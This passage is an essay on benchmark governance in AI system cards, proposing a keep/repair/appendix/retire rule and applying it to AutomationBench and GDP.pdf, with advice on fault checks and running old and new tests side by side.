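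All three office benchmarks stayed, so these two cards contain no example of a developer retiring a distractor-heavy test over doubts about its validity. They also don't show that Anthropic examined the tests' validity and decided in their favour.

Changes like these matter more when no other developer reports the same test. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* examined 231 benchmarks in model releases from 2025 and found that 63.2% were used by only one developer. If that developer drops the benchmark, its series of scores may end. This is less of a risk for AutomationBench because Moonshot AI and Artificial Analysis also report results on it.

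Artificial Analysis handles old tests more openly. Its methodology page sorts tests into three groups: nine that count towards its main index, others it runs but leaves out of the index (including Harvey's legal benchmark and GDPval), and 14 legacy tests. The page still documents methods for legacy tests, including prompts for MMLU-Pro and the AIME 2025 maths problems, so outsiders can see how the company obtained its old scores.

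At least five of the legacy tests have a newer version or a refined selection of questions in the current index. For example, HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, has replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam. Others, such as MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, have no direct successor in the index. The "legacy" label covers both groups, so readers can't tell from it whether a test became too easy, turned out to be faulty or cost too much to run.

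### A rule with four outcomes

A developer could make these decisions more consistently by setting a rule before it tests the new model. The rule below uses evidence on faults, ablations, human performance and saturation.

| Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep | Faults are too rare to explain the differences between models; fair distractors lower scores more than harmless padding does; qualified people pass most tasks; leading models still differ clearly |
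| Repair | Faults or unfair distractors could explain much of the result, or nobody has run the necessary checks, and the owner can put this right |
| Move to an appendix | The tasks appear sound, but the leading models score about the same without having mastered them, or the score supports only a narrow claim |
| Retire | Leading models have reached the highest achievable score and also pass control tasks without traps, or the owner can't repair the faults or replace leaked tasks |

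Checking for faulty tasks should come first, because the other evidence means little if the answer key is wrong. Experts can do this by attempting a random sample of tasks without seeing the key. The number of tasks they need depends on the claim being checked. On AutomationBench, for example, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 4.5 points, and faulty tasks could account for the whole lead only if they made up at least 4.5% of the test. If experts find no faults in about 70 random tasks, the true rate is probably below 4.5%.

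If removing the distractors barely raises the score, the benchmark may still be a good measure of office work, but the developer shouldn't present it in the system card as a measure of resistance to misleading material. If removing them raises the score a lot, someone has to check that the most damaging distractors are fair.

If qualified people also fail most of the tasks and the tasks contain no faults, the benchmark could still be useful in an appendix, reported next to the human baseline.

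A saturated benchmark should be retired only when models score near the highest achievable score, not when they are stuck at a low one. The share of tasks that experts have confirmed as solvable is a better estimate of that maximum than the best score so far. Control tasks are important at this stage to check that the models haven't only learned to be suspicious.

A benchmark's owner shouldn't be able to postpone the checks forever. A benchmark that needs repair could stay in the main results for two more system cards, with a note on the missing evidence, and then move to the appendix if the evidence is still missing.

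### AutomationBench and GDP.pdf under the rule

AutomationBench needs repair. It still distinguishes between models and covers work that companies want to automate, but nobody has published a fault rate, an ablation or a human baseline for it. Some of its checks are doubtful, such as the one on phone number formats. The missing evidence can be gathered, since Zapier could have experts attempt a sample of the held-out tasks, and an ablation needs only the public ones.

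The repairs are also fairly urgent. On Artificial Analysis' version, the current leader scores about 30 points more than Claude Fable 5 did in July. At that pace, the benchmark could saturate before anyone establishes how much of its difficulty comes from the distractors. Until then, developers should keep it in their main results as a test of automation in simulated office software, without suggesting that the score measures resistance to distractors.

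The decision on GDP.pdf is closer, but it belongs in an appendix for now. Its documents are real, and experts checked the questions. However, the top three models' scores are too close to tell the models apart, and because Surge AI kept only questions that models had failed, the score supports only a narrow claim about difficult cases.

Anthropic's choice of metric makes the test even less informative, because with tools all five models in its September comparison score within three points of one another. A developer that keeps the benchmark in its main results should at least report the all-pass rate too. Surge AI could strengthen the case for keeping it by publishing scores on the rejected questions and a human baseline. Retiring the benchmark now would be premature, because it still separates strong models from weak ones and the errors models make on it are useful to developers.

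### Overlap and a reason for every removal

When a developer replaces a test, it should run both the old and new tests on the same models for at least two consecutive cards. The September card shows the problem with skipping this step. In July, Opus 5 scored 43.3% on FrontierBench, a set of science and engineering tasks. The September card dropped FrontierBench and reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers very similar subjects. A reader who compared the two cards would see a 12.5-point improvement, even though the scores come from different tests.

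But Anthropic also ran the older model, Opus 5, on the newer test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 52.3%. Fable 5.1 leads it there by only 3.5 points, and each score has a standard error of up to two points. This comparison prevented a large misreading of the gap between the models. If Anthropic had also run Fable 5.1 on FrontierBench, readers would know whether its lead was similar there.

Overlap is especially important for office benchmarks because a replacement may change the kind of clutter. Suppose a developer replaces AutomationBench with a test that uses a real company's files, and a new model scores 20 points higher on it than the previous model did on AutomationBench. Without results for older models on both tests, readers couldn't tell whether the new model was better or no longer faced planted decoys.

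Running the old and new tests side by side costs money, so a developer could limit the overlap to two or three older models and a random sample of tasks. It should still publish the new model's score on the old test. Otherwise it could see a poor result, decide the test was outdated, and remove it without anyone knowing.

The published reason for removing a benchmark can be short, but it should give the benchmark's last version, the final scores, the evidence for removing it and the name of any replacement. For example, a developer retiring a hypothetical renewal benchmark might write that the five leading models passed 95% to 97% of the held-out tasks, compared with 96% for experienced sales staff, and raised false alarms on only 2% of the control tasks. The developer might add that a benchmark of supplier payments will replace it after two system cards have included both.
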